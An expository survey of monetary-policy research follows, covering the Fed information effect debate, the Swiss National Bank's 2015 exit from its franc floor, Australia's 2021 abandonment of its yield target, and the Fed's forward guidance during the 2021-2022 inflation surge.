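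Nakamura and Steinsson found that forecasters raised their growth forecasts after surprise rises in interest rates. In the New Keynesian model, such rises reduce spending, so forecasters should have lowered their forecasts. Campbell, Evans and colleagues had reported in 2012 that forecasters also lowered their unemployment forecasts after these surprises. In *The Event-Study Activity Puzzle*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) estimated the size of these effects for 1994 to 2010. When the policy rate that investors expected a year ahead rose by one percentage point on the day of a Fed announcement, forecasters raised their growth forecast for the next quarter by 0.66 points and lowered their unemployment forecast by 0.21 points.

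*An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (Bauer and Swanson, 2023) repeats the calculation with Nakamura and Steinsson's announcements and then over a longer period. The table gives the average change in forecasts for the next three quarters, in percentage points, for a surprise rise of one percentage point, with standard errors in brackets.

| Announcements | Growth | Unemployment | Inflation |
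|---|---|---|---|
| 120 from 1995 to March 2014, without the worst of the financial crisis | +0.92 (0.38) | −0.17 (0.29) | +0.06 (0.25) |
| 217 from 1990 to June 2019 | +0.33 (0.30) | −0.39 (0.19) | +0.29 (0.17) |
| 206 from 1990 to June 2019, scheduled meetings only | +0.54 (0.33) | −0.30 (0.25) | +0.27 (0.20) |

All nine estimates have the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts, but only two are at least twice their standard error, and those two concern different forecasts in different periods. The surprises explain at most 6% of the variation in forecasts. For a typical surprise of five basis points, even the largest estimate in the table implies a change of only about 0.05 points in the growth forecast.

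### What the Fed might know

Christina and David Romer argued in 2000 that the Fed had substantial information about future inflation that private forecasters lacked, and that people could infer it from the Fed's rate changes. Faust, Swanson and Wright replied in 2004 that this result came from the Volcker disinflation. Outside that episode, the Fed's inflation forecasts were no better than private ones. Private forecasters doubted Volcker's resolve, so the Fed's advantage may have been that it knew its own intentions.

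Campbell, Evans and colleagues attributed the falling unemployment forecasts to Delphic guidance, in which the Fed forecasts the economy without promising anything. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues tested this with the Fed staff's forecasts, which stay secret for five years. They subtracted the Blue Chip forecasts from the staff's and used the differences to predict how investors' interest rate expectations would change on the day of a Fed meeting. They then divided each change into the part these differences predicted and the rest.

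When the predicted part rose by one percentage point, forecasters raised their growth forecast for the next quarter by 2.88 points. When the remainder rose, forecasts mostly moved as standard theory implies, but the estimates were small and too imprecise to rule out no effect. Oddly, differences from the previous meeting predicted the change, but differences from the current meeting did not. Campbell and Fisher's team think the committee needs time to agree on what new information means. It may also be that published data had since confirmed the staff's earlier view and investors had been slow to react to the data.

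Nakamura and Steinsson proposed that people learn about the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would keep output at capacity, from rate decisions. A central bank tries to follow this rate, so a surprise increase suggests that the bank thinks the natural rate is higher. Using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, they found that a surprise increase raised real interest rates for several years ahead about as much as it raised ordinary rates. Expected inflation hardly changed for the first three years and fell slightly for later years. The usual interpretation, that prices respond very slowly to weaker spending and the Fed therefore has great power over output, does not explain why growth forecasts rise.

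In Nakamura and Steinsson's model, about two thirds of the rise in real rates comes from a change in people's beliefs about the natural rate. If real rates rise by nine basis points, only about three of them are an actual tightening, so inflation falls only a little. People also expect more growth because they think the economy's capacity is growing faster. Nakamura and Steinsson chose the model's parameters to fit the growth forecasts, so matching those forecasts does not confirm the model. If forecasters raised their growth forecasts for some other reason, the two-thirds estimate is too high.

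Even a large information effect would not mean that the Fed causes growth by raising rates. People would have learned most of the news later from other sources, so the Fed's contribution is limited to what they do differently because they learn it sooner.

Jarociński and Karadi (2020) used share prices to separate news about monetary policy from news about the economy. Share prices should fall after a surprise tightening, because companies will sell less and investors will discount future profits more heavily. Good news about the economy should raise share prices and interest rates together. Jarociński and Karadi estimated that output falls after a surprise tightening and rises after good news about the economy. Using data up to 2023, Ai and Hu found in *A Model of Fed Information Effect* (2025) that share prices and interest rates moved in the same direction at about 30% of announcements.

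Some of these cases are probably chance, since both markets often move only slightly. Bauer and Swanson point out that very few of the information shocks that Jarociński and Karadi found were statistically significant. Changes in investors' appetite for risk can also move both markets. Anna Cieslak and Andreas Schrimpf allowed for this and found that information played a fairly small part in the Fed's announcements but a larger part in its minutes and its chair's speeches.

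### The same news for everyone

Bauer and Swanson explain the forecasts as a response to economic news that the Fed also responds to, which doesn't require anyone to learn about the economy from the Fed. The Blue Chip survey takes place in the first days of the month, the government usually publishes its jobs report on the first Friday, and the Fed's announcement comes on average on the 17th. Forecasters aren't surveyed again until the start of the next month. A weak jobs report can lead the Fed to cut its rate and forecasters to lower their growth forecasts. An economist who looks only at the Fed and the forecasts will think that the cut made forecasters more pessimistic.

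This works only if the Fed's response to the report surprises investors. Suppose the Fed cuts its rate by 0.7 points for each percentage point that output is below capacity, but investors think it cuts by 0.5. If the report shows output 2% below capacity, investors expect a cut of one point and the Fed cuts by 1.4. The surprise is the extra cut of 0.4 points, and it comes in the same month as the gloomier forecasts.

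The eight announcements that contribute most to Nakamura and Steinsson's result fit this account. Four came when the economy was clearly weakening (March 2001, September 2007, January 2008 and April 2008), and four came during expansions. In June 2003, for example, the Fed cut its rate by less than markets expected, a surprise tightening, after good news about output.

Bauer and Swanson found that a short list of economic and financial news explained 64% of the variation in unemployment forecasts and 40% in growth forecasts. When they included such news in the regressions, the effect of a surprise changed to the sign that standard theory predicts. They also asked the 52 forecasters in the Blue Chip panel how Fed announcements affect their forecasts. Most said they either left their forecasts alone or changed them in the standard direction. Share prices and exchange rates reacted to the eight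 influential announcements as they did to the others. The Fed staff's forecasts were almost exactly as accurate as the Blue Chip average.

The comparison of accuracy is weaker evidence against the information effect than it looks. An average of 50 forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones, so a Fed that only matches the average can still teach many forecasters something. Even a forecaster who is as accurate as the Fed should move halfway towards its estimate if their errors are unrelated. The survey is more direct evidence, although it depends on forecasters describing their own habits correctly. Bauer and Swanson limit their conclusions to announcements after meetings and leave open what people learn from the chair's speeches.

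### Three sources of one surprise

Martinez and Sinclair (2025), in *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand*, set out the rival explanations in a single equation, which they take from Jarociński and Karadi's recent work:

surprise = (*a* − *a*ᵖ)*x*ᵖ + *a*(*x*ᵇ − *x*ᵖ) + *e*

Here *a* is how strongly the bank responds to output, and *a*ᵖ is how strongly people think it does. The bank's estimate of output relative to capacity is *x*ᵇ, and people's estimate is *x*ᵖ. The last term, *e*, is any departure from the bank's usual rule. The first term is Bauer and Swanson's explanation, and the information effect comes from the second.

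Suppose that *a* is 0.7, *a*ᵖ is 0.5, the bank thinks output is 2% above capacity and people think it is 1% above. The rule gives a rate 1.4 points above normal, but people expected 0.5. Of the 0.9-point surprise, 0.2 comes from the misjudged rule and 0.7 from the different view of output, but people see only the total. If they still think *a* is 0.5 and assume the bank is following its rule, they will divide 1.4 by 0.5 and conclude that the bank thinks output is 2.8% above capacity, so their mistake about the rule leads them to misjudge the economy too.

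Ricco and Savini (2025), in *Decomposing Monetary Policy Surprises*, argue that the first term can explain the anomaly only if investors consistently misjudge the Fed's response in the same direction, because otherwise their errors would cancel out. They find no steady drift in the Fed's rule that would keep investors' estimates lagging behind it. Economists have found similar anomalies for the European Central Bank, the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and South Africa's central bank. It is hard to see why investors everywhere would underestimate their central bank's response, particularly in the euro area, where critics usually accuse the bank of responding too weakly.

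Ricco and Savini also prefer the information effect because it needs fewer assumptions. That is a weaker argument, since other researchers have found directly that investors often underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to public news. Statistical controls don't decide the matter either, because the staff's forecasts and public news are too similar to show which one investors were responding to. Bauer and Swanson found that the staff's forecasts no longer helped explain surprises once they controlled for public news, while Miranda-Agrippino and Ricco found that public news no longer predicted surprises once they controlled for the staff's forecasts.

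### Surprises when the Fed is silent

*Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn't Speak*, a New York Fed staff report by Miranda-Agrippino and Williams (2026), measures changes in futures prices in the half hour around the release of inflation figures and jobs reports, from 1997 to January 2025, excluding the two worst pandemic years. These releases give investors information about the economy but none directly about the Fed's rule. If investors' mistakes about the rule were the only reason that old news predicts surprises, old news should not predict how futures prices react to these releases.

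When the number of new jobs was one standard deviation higher than forecasters expected, the interest rate that investors expected a year ahead tended to rise by about 2.2 basis points around the Fed's next statement, and by about the same amount around the next month's jobs report. Miranda-Agrippino and Williams found no consistent pattern at two in the afternoon on the same days, a time when no data came out. Removing the days when a speech or testimony by the Fed's chair overlapped with the data made hardly any difference.

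The result is evidence that misjudgment of the Fed's rule is not the whole explanation. Miranda-Agrippino and Williams conclude that people learn about the economy from the Fed much as they do from data. But the same pattern would appear if investors were slow to absorb public news and caught up whenever something drew their attention to it, even if the Fed told them nothing new. The relation is also weak and unstable. Old news explains under 7% of the variation around Fed statements and under 4% around jobs reports, and after 2020 a strong jobs report predicted a fall in expected rates around the next data release instead of a rise.

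### Published projections

Four times a year the Fed releases its officials' projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and the policy rate, and since 2013 it has done so at the same moment as its statement. Martinez and Sinclair, in a draft revised in June 2026, compared these meetings with the others and found that surprises were typically two to three times as large when projections accompanied the statement. Before 2008, when there were no projections, surprises in the corresponding months were about the same size as in other months. The same was true from 2008 to 2012, when the projections came out after the half-hour window had closed.

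Since December 2017, Bloomberg has asked 30 to 50 economists and investors before each of these meetings what they expect the officials' median projections to be. Martinez and Sinclair subtracted these expectations from the published figures, and the differences accounted for essentially all the extra size of the surprises. A predictable response to public news is unlikely to be the cause, because they began with surprises from which Bauer and Swanson had removed the influence of that news.

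Their design does not separate officials' views of the economy from their plans for interest rates, because the Fed publishes both at once. A combination of projections that included the policy rate explained 65% of the variation in surprises at these meetings. The figure fell to about 30% when they kept only the part of the rate projections that moved with the other projections. Even that part could reflect a change in the committee's priorities, since officials who intend to be stricter about inflation will also project lower inflation and higher unemployment.

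### News about the Fed's own aims

In Ai and Hu's model, the Fed knows no more about the economy than anyone else, but it knows its own long-run objective. Investors infer that objective from its decisions, as people do in the reputation models of the 1980s. When investors are very unsure about the objective, an unexpectedly tight decision convinces them that policy will be tight for years, so they expect lower output and inflation over the long run. Share prices fall. Market interest rates fall too, because people who expect to be poorer want to save more. An economist using Jarociński and Karadi's method would class this as bad news about the economy.

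Ai and Hu support their model with the finding that shares and rates move together more often when investors are more uncertain about monetary policy. But investors are often unsure about policy because they are unsure about the economy, which would also make an ordinary information effect stronger. Their model also requires a strict central bank to lower output for as long as it stays strict, whereas in Barro and Gordon's model output returns to normal once people expect the lower inflation.

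### Changing what people infer

People can predict a decision that follows from a rule they know and data they have seen, so it should have no information effect. Nakamura and Steinsson therefore warn against using surprises to estimate the effects of ordinary, predictable policy. They also think the Fed may be right to worry that a surprise cut will make people pessimistic, at least at the zero lower bound. A central bank whose rate is already at zero cannot cut it further in response to bad news, so they suggest that it may be best not to reveal the news.

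Publishing a forecast separately from a rate decision can make the decision easier to interpret. Until 2015 the Bank of England released its inflation forecast several days after its rate decision. According to Martinez and Sinclair, Paul Hubert found that these releases reduced the information effect, because they helped investors work out how much of a decision reflected the Bank's view of the economy.

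The wording of a statement may matter as well. From February 2000 to June 2003, the Fed's statements described risks to the economy but said nothing direct about future policy. Lunsford (2019), in *Policy Language and Information Effects in the Early Days of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, found that share prices and growth forecasts rose then when an announcement led investors to expect higher rates. In August 2003 the Fed added that it could keep policy easy "for a considerable period". From then until May 2006, when investors came to expect higher rates, share prices fell and the extra interest that risky borrowers paid went up, as standard theory predicts.

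Lunsford concludes that people infer less about the economy when the bank says what it intends to do. Bauer and Swanson attribute the earlier pattern to the Fed's response to a weakening economy in early 2001 and an improving one in mid-2003. Each period contains fewer than thirty scheduled meetings, so a few unusual months could explain the difference.

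## Two explicit commitments abandoned: Switzerland in 2015 and Australia in 2021

When the Fed wrote "for a considerable period" in 2003, it remained free to decide how long that was. Two other central banks later made promises that left them far less room. In 2011 the Swiss National Bank (SNB) promised to keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, and in 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia promised to hold the yield on three-year government bonds at about 0.25%. Anyone could check these targets against market prices. Both banks met them almost without exception while the promises lasted, and both abandoned them within days of last defending them.

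### The franc floor, 2011 to 2015

During the euro area's debt crisis, investors moved money into Swiss francs for safety. The franc became so expensive that Swiss exporters struggled and the Swiss National Bank (SNB) feared falling prices. On 6 September 2011 the SNB set a minimum of 1.20 francs per euro and said it would buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities" to enforce it. The franc immediately lost about 8% of its value, according to Reuters' *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc* (2011). The SNB had to defend this floor alone, since the European Central Bank only took note of the decision in its *Statement of the Governing Council of the ECB* (2011).

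The SNB could create as many francs as it needed to buy euros and keep the franc from rising. A central bank trying to stop its currency from falling has to sell foreign money instead, which can run out. The risk for the SNB was that its euro holdings would keep growing, and it would lose money on them if the franc ever rose.

Pressure on the floor was greatest in the spring and summer of 2012, when the SNB bought large amounts of euros. Jermann (2016), in *Financial Markets’ Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor*, estimated that without the floor a euro would then have cost about one franc. The pressure eased after the European Central Bank announced a programme of unlimited bond purchases in September 2012, and in 2013 the euro traded well above 1.20.

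In August 2014 Mario Draghi, the European Central Bank's president, hinted at further unconventional measures, which would weaken the euro. Interest rates abroad had also fallen almost to the Swiss level, so investors gave up very little by holding francs. The euro slid throughout the first half of January 2015. On 12 January the SNB's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said that the floor "must remain the cornerstone of our monetary policy" (Funke, Loermann and Moessner, 2017, *The Discontinuation of the EUR/CHF Minimum Exchange Rate in January 2015*).

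Three days later the SNB ended the floor with immediate effect. It also cut the interest rate on banks' deposits to −0.75% to make francs less attractive. The euro briefly fell to 0.8591 francs, according to Moneyland's *Swiss National Bank Ditches Euro Exchange Floor*, so the franc had gained about 40% against it. Swissinfo's *Swiss National Bank scraps exchange rate ceiling* reported that leading Swiss companies lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

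Some of the heaviest losses fell on people who had relied on the floor. Many small traders had bet on the euro because it seemed unable to fall. A trader who put up 2,000 francs to hold 100,000 francs' worth of euros would lose 15,000 francs in a 15% fall, which is the whole stake plus 13,000 francs owed to the broker. The American broker FXCM said its clients owed it about $225 million, and it needed a $300 million loan to survive. The British arm of another broker, Alpari, became insolvent. In Poland, several hundred thousand households had mortgages in francs, and their debts rose by roughly a fifth in zloty in a day. The SNB reported a loss of about 50 billion francs for the first half of 2015.

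### Why the SNB gave no notice

Suppose the SNB had announced on a Monday that the floor would end on Friday, and everyone expected the euro to be worth 1.05 francs after that. An investor could borrow 100 million euros, sell them to the SNB for 120 million francs, and buy them back on Friday for 105 million. The investor would make 15 million francs, less a week's interest, at the SNB's expense. Since the SNB had promised to buy without limit, everyone with access to credit would do the same. The SNB could avoid these losses only by refusing to buy, so announcing a Friday end would in practice end the floor on Monday.

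Hinting at the exit would have been nearly as bad. If investors had thought there was an even chance that the SNB would drop the floor, selling the same 100 million euros at 1.20 would have offered an expected gain of about 7.5 million francs. They would have risked little, since the euro was under such pressure that it was unlikely to rise much even if the floor held. Jermann notes that doubt about such a policy invites inflows, which force the bank to buy more foreign currency and can make the policy very expensive. Thomas Jordan, the SNB's chairman, said after the exit that a bank leaving such a policy has to take the market by surprise.

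This also means investors could learn nothing from the assurances. An official who expected the floor to last for years and one who knew it would end on Thursday both had to say on Monday that it would stay. Tough and weak central banks can act alike in the same way in the reputation models of the 1980s. Even "no comment" would have been a hint, because officials had always confirmed the floor before.

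### What option prices showed about investors' doubts

Investors who doubted the floor could still buy put options on the euro. A put with an agreed price of 1.18 francs is worthless if the euro never falls below 1.20, so any positive price shows that somebody thinks the floor might not hold.

To turn an option's price into a probability, an economist has to assume how far the euro would fall. Suppose a three-month put with an agreed price of 1.20 costs 0.02 francs. If the euro would fall to 1.10 without the floor, the put would pay 0.10, so the chance that the SNB abandons the floor is about 20%. If the SNB would only lower the floor and the euro would settle at 1.16, the put would pay 0.04, and the same price implies a 50% chance. Jermann assumed that the SNB would abandon the floor altogether. Hertrich and Zimmermann (2015), in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*, assumed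 that it would lower the floor to a level everyone believed it would defend. This probably accounts for much of the difference between their estimates. The table gives the chance that the floor would fail within three months.

| Period | Jermann | Hertrich and Zimmermann |
|---|---|---|
| First months, late 2011 | Often over 25% | Falling from 50% to below 40% |
| Mid-2012, during heavy purchases | About 10% | Around 50% in the second quarter |
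| Summer 2014, before late August | About 5% | Between zero and 30% since early 2013 |
| Last months | About 20% | Close to 50% |

The estimates differ most for mid-2012. Jermann concluded that the SNB's purchases had convinced investors that it would defend the floor, while Hertrich and Zimmermann found that doubts persisted until the European Central Bank acted. Funke and colleagues, whose method did not assume a particular exchange rate after an exit, estimated break probabilities for that period closer to Hertrich and Zimmermann's. They also found that the floor lost some credibility whenever the euro came close to it, so investors seem to have trusted the promise most when the SNB did not have to act on it.

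Option prices also responded to events. In late 2014, Switzerland was due to vote on a proposal to make the SNB hold 20% of its assets in gold and never sell any. This would have made it very hard for the SNB to keep buying euros. Jermann estimates that the chance of the floor lasting another three months fell to about 75% in mid-October, then recovered to about 90% in late November as polls turned against the proposal. Voters rejected it on 30 November.

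The end of the floor still came as a shock. Hertrich and Zimmermann calculated that investors saw an even chance of a new floor at about 1.15 francs, a much smaller change than removing the floor. Funke and colleagues found some evidence that adding one-month exit probabilities improved on a forecast of no change in the exchange rate, but option prices did not predict the full range of later movements. Option prices can also overstate doubt because people pay extra for insurance, though Funke and colleagues found that a reasonable allowance for this made little difference.

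### Australia's three-year yield target

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its policy rate to 0.25% and set a target of about 0.25% for the yield on a government bond due in April 2023. The target matched the bank's expectation that its policy rate would stay very low for several years. The Reserve Bank chose a three-year term because Australian banks mostly borrow and lend at fairly short terms. The yield fell from 0.58% to 0.34% on the day of the announcement.

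At first, the Reserve Bank of Australia needed to buy few bonds to defend the target. Its *Review of the Yield Target*, from June 2022, puts the total bought for this purpose at A$36 billion, a tenth of all the bonds the bank bought during the pandemic. For months at a time, it bought none to defend the target. In autumn 2020 it moved the target to a bond due in April 2024, and in November it lowered both the target and the policy rate to 0.10%.

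In February 2021, good vaccine news and large US government spending raised yields around the world. The Reserve Bank of Australia bought A$7 billion of bonds in late February. It also charged more to lend out the target bond, which raised the cost of betting against the target by borrowing the bond and selling it. The yield returned to about 0.10%, but the rates that commercial banks use to price their loans did not follow it down. Investors had begun to expect a rise in the policy rate before 2024, and the target now held down little besides the yield on the bond itself. In a New York Fed staff report that the bank cites, Lucca and Wright called the target's effect by then "super narrow".

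On 27 October 2021 official figures showed that prices had risen 3% over the year, and the bond's yield went above 0.20%. The bank usually announced purchases at 11:15 in the morning, but it announced none on Thursday 28 October or on Friday. By the close on Friday the yield had risen from 0.24% to 0.77%. Philip Lowe, the bank's governor, later explained that he had faced a choice between waiting a few days for the board to meet and buying in a thin market to defend a target that was losing credibility. The board ended the target on 2 November.

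Like the SNB, the bank could not have given notice, because investors would have sold it their bonds at the target price before the target ended. It already owned about 60% of the April 2024 bond. But the losses were much smaller than in Switzerland. When the yield on a bond with two and a half years left rises from 0.24% to 0.77%, its price falls by only about 1.3%. Three-year market rates had already risen, so they hardly moved between the inflation figures and the end of the target. The Swiss floor had held down the franc's price in euros, so ending it changed that price for everyone at once.

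The bank also lost money on the bonds. It had bought them by creating deposits on which it owes interest. At a deposit rate of 2.5%, it loses A$24 million a year on every A$1 billion of bonds yielding 0.10%. In June 2022 the bank estimated the total loss at A$1 billion to A$2 billion, less than the likely cost of its other pandemic measures.

### How "2024" became a promise

The Reserve Bank of Australia also gave guidance on its policy rate, with a condition and, from late 2020, a date. Its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* describes how the wording changed.

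| Date | What the board said about the first rise | Yield target |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Not until it is confident that inflation will stay between 2% and 3% | 0.25%, bond due April 2023 |
| November 2020 | Not until actual inflation is sustainably in that range, so not expected "for at least three years" | 0.10%, bond due April 2024 |
| February 2021 | Conditions not expected "until 2024 at the earliest" | Unchanged |
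| July 2021 | Not before 2024 in its "central scenario" | Not extended to the next bond |
| November 2021 | 2024 still possible, but so is an earlier rise | Ended |
| May 2022 | Policy rate raised by 0.25 points | |

By its own account the board kept its word, since it judged in May 2022 that inflation had met the condition for raising rates. When asked in February 2021 whether his pledge was too good to be true, Lowe had replied, "I haven't pledged anything." But many people had taken the guidance to mean that rates would not rise before 2024, and they thought the bank had broken a promise. They had understood the date as a commitment (Odyssean guidance), when it was a forecast (Delphic guidance).

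The bank gave several reasons for the misunderstanding. People find a year easier to remember than a set of conditions, and officials often repeated "2024". The board considered saying more about the uncertainty but worried this would "muddy" its message of support. It never publicly discussed what would happen if the economy did better than expected. Lowe's remark that wages would probably have to grow by more than 3% a year led some commentators to think the bank had a wage target.

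The yield target also made the date difficult to change. If the bank had said in mid-2021 that rates might rise in 2023, investors would not have wanted a bond due in April 2024 at a yield of 0.10%. Dropping the date would therefore have undermined the target, which seemed to confirm the date for as long as it remained in place. The bank had said from the start that it would end the target before raising its policy rate. But it had never said that it might end the target before the bond matured, and it had repeated its commitment several times.

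Investors began to doubt the date more than a year before the first rate rise, and market rates reflected their doubts. Households had less reason to follow those rates. By October 2022 the policy rate was 2.6%, so a family with a variable-rate mortgage of A$500,000 was paying about A$12,500 a year more in interest than in April. The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022) described public anger about mortgage bills and quoted the bank's admission of "considerable reputational damage".

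### The case for breaking the promises

Jordan told the SNB's shareholders in April 2015 that the euro's slide had made the floor impossible to maintain without purchases "of rapidly increasing magnitude", according to a summary of his speech, *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*. The European Central Bank (ECB) announced a very large bond-buying programme a week after the SNB dropped the floor, so the pressure was likely to grow. In 2012, by contrast, the SNB had been able to wait for the ECB to calm the markets. *Foreign Exchange Interventions under a One-Sided Target Zone Regime* (Hertrich, 2020) presents a model for estimating in advance how much currency a bank may have to buy to defend such a floor, and its results agree with the SNB's explanation.

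The SNB could always have created more francs to defend the floor, but it decided that the floor was no longer worth its cost. Each further 100 billion euros bought at 1.20 would have lost it 15 billion francs if the euro later settled at 1.05. But abandoning the floor made imports cheaper when the SNB already expected prices to fall slightly. Swiss consumer prices fell by about 1.1% in 2015, compared with the 0.1% it had forecast in December, although cheaper oil was partly responsible.

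The Australian case is clearer, because keeping the target would have added to inflation, which reached nearly 8% at the end of 2022, to protect a promise that had already stopped lowering most borrowers' rates. To hold the yield on the April 2024 bond at 0.10%, the Reserve Bank of Australia would have had to keep its policy rate near 0.10% too. Otherwise, investors would have sold it all their holdings of that bond and put the money in short-term deposits.

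Krugman had described this difficulty for Japan. The usual argument for keeping a burdensome promise is that people will believe the next one. The Australian bank cites work by Taisuke Nakata, who found that whether a central bank should break a promise depends on how much credibility it would lose and on how often and how badly it expects to need such promises again.

Both banks could have abandoned their commitments earlier with little disruption. Jermann estimates that the euro would have been worth close to 1.20 francs without any floor for much of the time between late 2012 and summer 2014. In September 2021 the Australian bond yielded about 0.01%, well below the target, so the bank could have dropped the target without setting off a rush to sell. Its staff had discussed doing so in July, partly to avoid a forced exit later, and in 2022 the bank concluded that ending the target earlier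 would have been better. But at such times keeping a promise seems harmless and still offers some insurance, so a bank sees little reason to withdraw it.

The form of a promise also affects how easily a central bank can end it. Australia's main bond purchase programme, which reached A$281 billion, wound down fairly smoothly because the country's central bank promised to buy a stated amount over a few months and let the market set the price. When it announced the end, prices could adjust at once, and nobody had the right to sell to it at the old price. Shorter promises are also easier to end. A bond pays its face value at maturity, so a yield target that lasts until then ends without a jump, whereas a currency floor has no such date. New Zealand's central bank promised in March 2020 to hold its rate for at least a year, then switched to guidance that depended on conditions. Australia's central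 bank now says any future yield target should be short enough for it to be very confident of keeping it.

### Whether people believed the banks less afterwards

In June 2022 the Reserve Bank of Australia called the damage to its credibility an open question, but expected that similar commitments might work less well in future. In November it reported that markets had generally anticipated its recent rate changes quite accurately. Investors thus understood its short-term intentions while it was raising rates to fight inflation, but they had good reason to expect those increases anyway. Their accuracy is weak evidence of whether they would believe a promise to keep rates low for three years.

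The political consequences were easier to see. In July 2022 the Australian government ordered an independent review of the bank, which the RBA Review (2023) describes as the first comprehensive one since the 1990s. Attacks on the bank's credibility after its early rate rises had strengthened calls for such an inquiry, according to CEDA's *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022).

The studies of the Swiss floor measure what investors believed before the exit, so they cannot show whether investors trusted the SNB less afterward. After the exit, the SNB said it would buy foreign currency "as necessary", without naming an exchange rate or an amount. The Australian bank also went back to vaguer guidance about the near future, and considers it unlikely that it will use a yield target again. It is hard for investors to tell whether either bank has failed to do what such vague statements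 promise, and economists cannot use them to measure how much investors would believe a new numerical promise.

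## Forward guidance and the late response to inflation, 2020 to 2022

Critics attacked the Swiss and Australian central banks for abandoning promises, but accused the Fed of keeping one too long. Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure passed 2% in March 2021, but the Fed did not raise its policy rate until a year later, when inflation was about 6%.

The promise was a response to the previous decade. In December 2015 the Fed began to raise its interest rate because unemployment was down to 5% and officials thought inflation would rise if unemployment fell much further. By July 2019 unemployment was 3.7% and inflation was still under 2%. Many officials concluded that they had tightened too early and that fewer people had jobs as a result. They also feared that if people came to expect inflation below 2%, interest rates would fall too, and the Fed would reach the zero lower bound more often.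 The Fed reviewed its strategy in 2019 and 2020, holding public events around the country and discussing the review at five consecutive meetings, according to English and Sack (2024).

### Three commitments in four months

Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, announced the new framework on 27 August 2020. After inflation had been persistently below 2%, the Fed would aim for inflation moderately above 2% "for some time", so that it averaged 2%. This was a loose version of the price-level path that Eggertsson and Woodford had recommended, and the Fed did not define "moderately" or "for some time". The Fed would also now respond only to shortfalls from maximum employment, whereas it had previously tried to correct deviations in either direction.

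On 16 September the rate-setting committee turned the framework into guidance. It said it expected to keep its rate between 0% and 0.25% until employment had reached the level it considered the maximum, and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time. Two members dissented. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed wanted to hold the rate there until core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had reached 2% on a sustained basis. Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed wanted more freedom to act once the recovery was on track. In December the committee added that it would buy at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" towards its goals.

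Officials then expected inflation to take about three years to reach 2%. The table shows the latest figures they had at each meeting, with inflation measured over twelve months.

| Meeting | Inflation | Unemployment | Policy rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 1.0% | 8.4% | 0–0.25% | Conditions for raising the rate |
| December 2020 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 0–0.25% | Condition for slowing purchases |
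| June 2021 | 3.6% | 5.8% | 0–0.25% | No change |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 0–0.25% | No change |
| November 2021 | 4.4% | 4.8% | 0–0.25% | Purchases begin to slow |
| December 2021 | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0–0.25% | Purchases slow twice as fast |
| March 2022 | 6.1% | 3.8% | 0.25–0.5% | First rise |

### How the conditions delayed the first rise

Through July 2020 the committee said it would hold its rate until it was confident that the economy was "on track" to reach its goals. In September it said it would wait until the economy had reached them. A rate rise takes several quarters to affect prices, so a bank that waits for the outcome will act late. Officials accepted the delay because they wanted to avoid repeating 2015, when the committee raised its rate before inflation had reached its target.

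Unlike the thresholds of December 2012, the 2020 guidance set no ceiling on inflation. Eggertsson and Kohn (2023) point out in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* that, read literally, it meant the Fed would tolerate any rate of inflation until employment reached its maximum. The 2012 thresholds would have left the Fed free to raise its rate by March 2021, when unemployment was down to 6.1%.

Holding the rate at zero also became more stimulating as expected inflation rose, because real rates fell. In *The Forward Guidance Trap*, Orphanides (2023) calculated expected real rates from market prices and found that they fell for over a year before the Fed first raised its rate. He compared the mistake to one Milton Friedman described in 1967, when Friedman warned that central banks cannot peg interest rates for more than very limited periods.

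Nobody can observe maximum employment directly, and the pandemic had distorted the usual indicators. In March 2021, 76.9% of Americans of prime working age had jobs, compared with 80.5% before the pandemic, which suggested a weak labour market. But there were 0.88 vacancies for every unemployed person, well above the average of 0.63 from 1993 to 2008. The ratio passed 1 in May 2021 and reached about 2 by March 2022. Kaplan and economists at the Dallas Fed warned in May 2021 that the labour market was much tighter than it looked, but the committee's public assessment hardly changed.

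The order in which the Fed planned to withdraw its support caused further delay. Officials intended to stop buying bonds before they raised interest rates. They also promised long notice before slowing the purchases, to avoid another market shock like that of 2013. They began slowing in November 2021 at a pace that would have ended purchases in the middle of 2022, then doubled the pace in December. The last purchases came shortly before the first rate rise. Powell argued in December that it would make no sense to add support with one tool while removing it with another. Eggertsson and Kohn disagree, arguing that bond yields respond mainly to the total amount investors expect the Fed to buy. That total is more or less settled once the Fed announces a schedule, so the Fed could have raised rates while the last purchases continued.

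Romer and Romer doubt that this order was decisive in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?* (2024), because the committee sped up the taper with little notice when it wanted to move faster.

The committee had said it would adjust its policy if risks emerged that could impede its goals, and the minutes of its September 2020 meeting described the guidance as "not an unconditional commitment". The committee never used this escape clause. In November 2021 Powell said that officials had not focused on whether to raise the rate, because employment had not yet reached its maximum. In December the committee agreed that inflation had more than met its condition, but it kept its rate at zero until employment met the other condition. The Fed's guidance was worded as a forecast, but the officials who wrote it seem to have treated it as a promise, as the Australian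 public had done with its central bank's forecast.

### Which part of the policy was at fault

Romer and Romer read the Fed's statements, minutes and leading officials' speeches from 2020 to 2022 to find out why it responded late to inflation. They conclude that the average inflation target hardly mattered. From August 2020 to May 2021, prices rose at an average annual rate of 3.8%, so the Fed had no past shortfall left to make up. The Fed's policy of ignoring employment above its maximum didn't matter either, since officials did not think employment had even reached its maximum until March 2022. Romer and Romer blame the Fed's ambitious view of what counted as maximum employment and, to a lesser extent, its refusal to act on forecasts.

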